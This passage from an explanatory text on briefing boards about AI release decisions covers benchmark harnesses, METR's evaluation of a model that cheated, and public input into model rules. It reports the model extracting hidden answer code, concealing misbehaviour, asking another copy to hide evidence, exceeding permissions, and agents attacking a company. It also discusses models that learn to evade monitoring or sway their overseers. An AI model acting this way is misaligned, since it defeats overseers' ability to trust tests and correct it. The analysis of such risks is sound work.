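Release decisions are harder to put in brief than they look. They seem even simpler than votes because the board can only release or hold, and AI companies and outside testers publish a score for almost everything. But each score depends on a judgement that the board can't see from the number, and the score may have little to do with the risk of harm.

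ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to write down. The other uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensing long conversations. With those features and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7 per cent, much higher than on the standard harness with the most reasoning allowed.

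The lower score lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The higher one is a better guide to what Astra can do for customers who have OpenAI's features. Comparing one model's higher score with another's lower score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own writers, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been tested on the standard harness. This made Astra look nearly 13 times as good, when the like-for-like figure is 8 times. OpenAI had explained the effect of the harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

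The choice of harness probably would not change a release decision, because a puzzle score is weak evidence of harm. The board in the opening example starts with a risk of 0.1 and should hold the release only if the risk goes above one-sixth, which means raising the odds of harm from 1:9 to more than 1:5. So a result should stop the release only if it is more than 1.8 times as likely to come from a harmful system as from a safe one. A puzzle score probably falls short of that by itself, since a safe and capable system would do just as well. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and says it is not claiming that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence. A director who hears "99.9 per cent" may still think that everything has changed.

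A score can also depend on a judgement about what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

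| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out of the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | over 270 | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

A customer who wants working software should count the cheating as failure. A board worried about break-ins may have more reason to count it as success, since getting around a test's rules takes some of the same skills as breaking into a system. The right number therefore depends on what the chooser cares about, and a tester who reports only one has made that choice for her. METR reported all three numbers and said that none was a robust measurement.

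METR also said that it did not believe Sol had reached the "Critical" level for a model's ability to improve AI systems, as defined in OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A board can use a yes-or-no judgment like this, but the time horizon contributed little to it. METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. A director who read "11.3 hours" next to "not Critical" could easily assume that METR had based its judgment on the time horizon.

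The verdict covers only one danger and uses a threshold that OpenAI wrote, and a company with more to lose might want a lower one. The board also can't tell from the verdict how close Sol came to the threshold. METR mostly tested what the model could do rather than what it was inclined to do, because it thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophes with current models.

Outsiders can only partly check the verdict. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR believed they would look only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But it also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on unpublished information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. This disclosure is useful to non-experts because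 they can judge the arrangement without being able to judge the tests.

### When fewer bad results are not good news

Some facts in METR's post mean the opposite of what a layperson would expect. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR took some comfort from this, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught these faults, it would probably also catch worse ones, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The board therefore can't rely on the number of incidents alone. It also has to know how good the monitoring is and whether training has rewarded the model for hiding things.

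This matters for a claim OpenAI made when it launched Astra. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra did so 0 per cent of the time.

The improvement may be real and important. But suppose that before the test the board saw a 60 per cent chance that the system was safe, a 30 per cent chance that it was openly harmful, and a 10 per cent chance that it was harmful but would behave well in tests. A perfect result rules out open harm and raises the chance of hidden harm to one in seven, which is just low enough for a release. If the board had instead started with 25 per cent for open harm and 15 for hidden harm, with the chance of safety still at 60, the same result would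 leave a risk of one in five, and the board should hold. The test result doesn't show which starting estimate is right. The directors will need an expert to judge that from how the company trained the model and what its internal workings show.

Also, if a model goes beyond its permission in none of 100 runs, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as 3 per cent. A summary for the board should therefore include the number of runs and whether both models had the same safeguards.

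Directors could ask the engineers for a probability of harm instead of scores, since the engineers can better combine the evidence. But experts often disagree about the probability. *The International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, has an executive summary and a longer summary for policymakers. On contested dangers, such as people losing control of AI systems, it describes the disagreement among experts rather than giving a single view.

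Knowing that experts disagree can change what a chooser does, even if the experts' average estimate stays the same. Suppose their average estimate of the risk is 0.15. If they all say 0.15, releasing is worth 1 to the board. It is also worth 1 if half say 0.01 and half say 0.29, and the board finds both camps equally credible. But if the board could wait for research that would show which camp was right, it would release if the risk was 0.01 and hold if it was 0.29, for an average of 4.7. Waiting is then worth up to 3.7 more than releasing now. The board can't calculate this from the average alone, or from being told only that experts disagree. It also needs to know what each camp thinks and what evidence would settle the dispute.

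### Saying what an AI system should aim at

A company that trains an AI system also has to decide what the system should aim at and which rules it should follow. Here the public is the expert, because people know what they want from AI systems, and the developers are the choosers. A list of rules summarizes what the public knows. Nobody can list the options in advance, because the system could follow countless different rules. The developers can't leave values to apply afterwards either, because the public's values are what they are trying to find out.

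No short list will be right for every situation, for much the same reason that a summary for unknown tasks has to keep the whole posterior. Two groups with different values will probably want different things in some future situation, and a list that is the same for both will then be wrong for at least one of them.

Companies have tried asking non-experts about particular cases instead of explaining a whole policy to them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, without asking them to read it. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about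 80 per cent of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

A non-expert can rank four answers in a few minutes, but OpenAI chose the requests and the answers. Participants who wanted a fifth answer could describe it in their explanation or in the scoring criteria they also wrote, but could not rank it. The 80 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, tossing a coin would produce agreement half the time. A more useful comparison would be how often the participants agreed with one another, because no single document can match people who want different things.

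OpenAI then had to turn the rankings into rules. A language model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes, and a researcher separately read the responses and did the same. The researcher concluded that people would want OpenAI's model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of dangers that don't show up in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

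That last step matters because many different rules could explain the same ranking. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both of the chatbot's answers ask what this means. The person who compared them preferred the longer one, and wrote that the shorter one sounded dismissive. From the ranking alone, a researcher might have concluded that people like detail.

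Bell and colleagues therefore built their rules from the reasons people gave for preferring an answer. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle, and a program groups similar principles together. The model then summarises the most typical ones in each group, and the program keeps those that best predict people's preferences. The team also used statements about how AI should behave that people had written before trying any models. They needed these because people rarely complain about safety after talking to a well-behaved chatbot. The reasons were mostly about whether an answer was direct and correct, while the general statements dealt much more with fairness and harm. So the rules people think of depend on whether they are asked before or after using the system.

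Participants preferred the resulting list to one based on rankings alone, and found it more coherent and more morally grounded. But models trained on the two lists scored almost the same on standard tests, though the one trained on the preferred list put more emphasis on ethics and safety in its answers. People can apparently judge which list they like better, but it is less clear that they can predict how a model trained on it will behave.

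*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a model to a judge who applies a law, and notes that the model's interpretation of a principle may vary with the principle's wording and with the cases the model has seen. It also describes an earlier project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's. A principle can win a vote like that because each voter interprets it differently.

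Broad principles are especially easy to accept. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss language model, describes a charter of 11 principles, such as being clear about what an AI system is and handling trade-offs openly. When the researchers showed the principles to Swiss residents, only 0.3 per cent of the answers expressed strong disagreement. This is good evidence that people don't object to the charter. But when hardly anyone says no, a survey is of little use for deciding what a charter should say, because no likely result would have changed it. The researchers would have learned more by asking which principle should give way when two conflict.

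A forum in November 2025 came closer to asking about trade-offs. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Outside organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, and participants could question experts. People were wary of agents handling medical or financial matters, but more open to them if the user had to approve the final step. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found similar caution in a separate survey of more than 1,000 people.

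"Only if I approve it first" is short, and developers can act on it. It also leaves later decisions to someone who will know more about the situation. But it works only if the user can tell whether the action is good, and a person who needs an agent to choose her investments may not be able to. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the results in much the same way. Meta helped organise the forum and has an interest in the answer, so it was sensible to have outsiders check the briefing.

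### Stating priorities now and correcting them later

People who want the public to help set the aims of AI systems can reasonably reply that nobody has to foresee every situation. The public can state its priorities now, see how the system behaves, and correct the rules when they go wrong. Each correction can be short because it concerns a case that has already come up. Laws work like this, and so does OpenAI's Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* as a living document that changes as people comment on it and as new cases appear.

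The reply works best when mistakes are easy to see and cheap to undo. Suppose the board is considering a list of aims that has a 25 per cent chance of leading to harm in some situation nobody has thought of. The stakes are the same as before, so the system gains 10 if the aims are good and loses 50 if they are harmful. Without any correction, using the list is worth −5. Now suppose that staff might notice the harm early and change the aims, which would reduce the loss to 5. If they notice it in time with probability *d*, using the list is worth

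$$0.75\times 10-0.25\,[5d+50(1-d)]=-5+11.25d$$

This is above zero if *d* is more than about 44 per cent. If the worst outcome were a loss of 500 instead of 50, staff would have to notice it in time in about 95 per cent of cases. So a company can rely on users to correct the rules about a chatbot's tone, but not the rules about helping someone build a weapon.

The chance of noticing is hard to estimate. People can overlook a harm because they lack the concepts to recognise it, or because the system has learned to produce whatever looks good to them, as with the fake diamond. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by Sol to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring found these attempts, but nobody can tell how many others it missed.

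An AI system may also change the priorities of the people who are supposed to correct it. If it can move opinions by more than 10 points in a short conversation, it could persuade its users that its mistakes were what they wanted. A company could guard against this by asking some non-users to judge the same cases. If users came to accept something that non-users still rejected, the company would have to find out whether the users had learned something or had only grown used to it.
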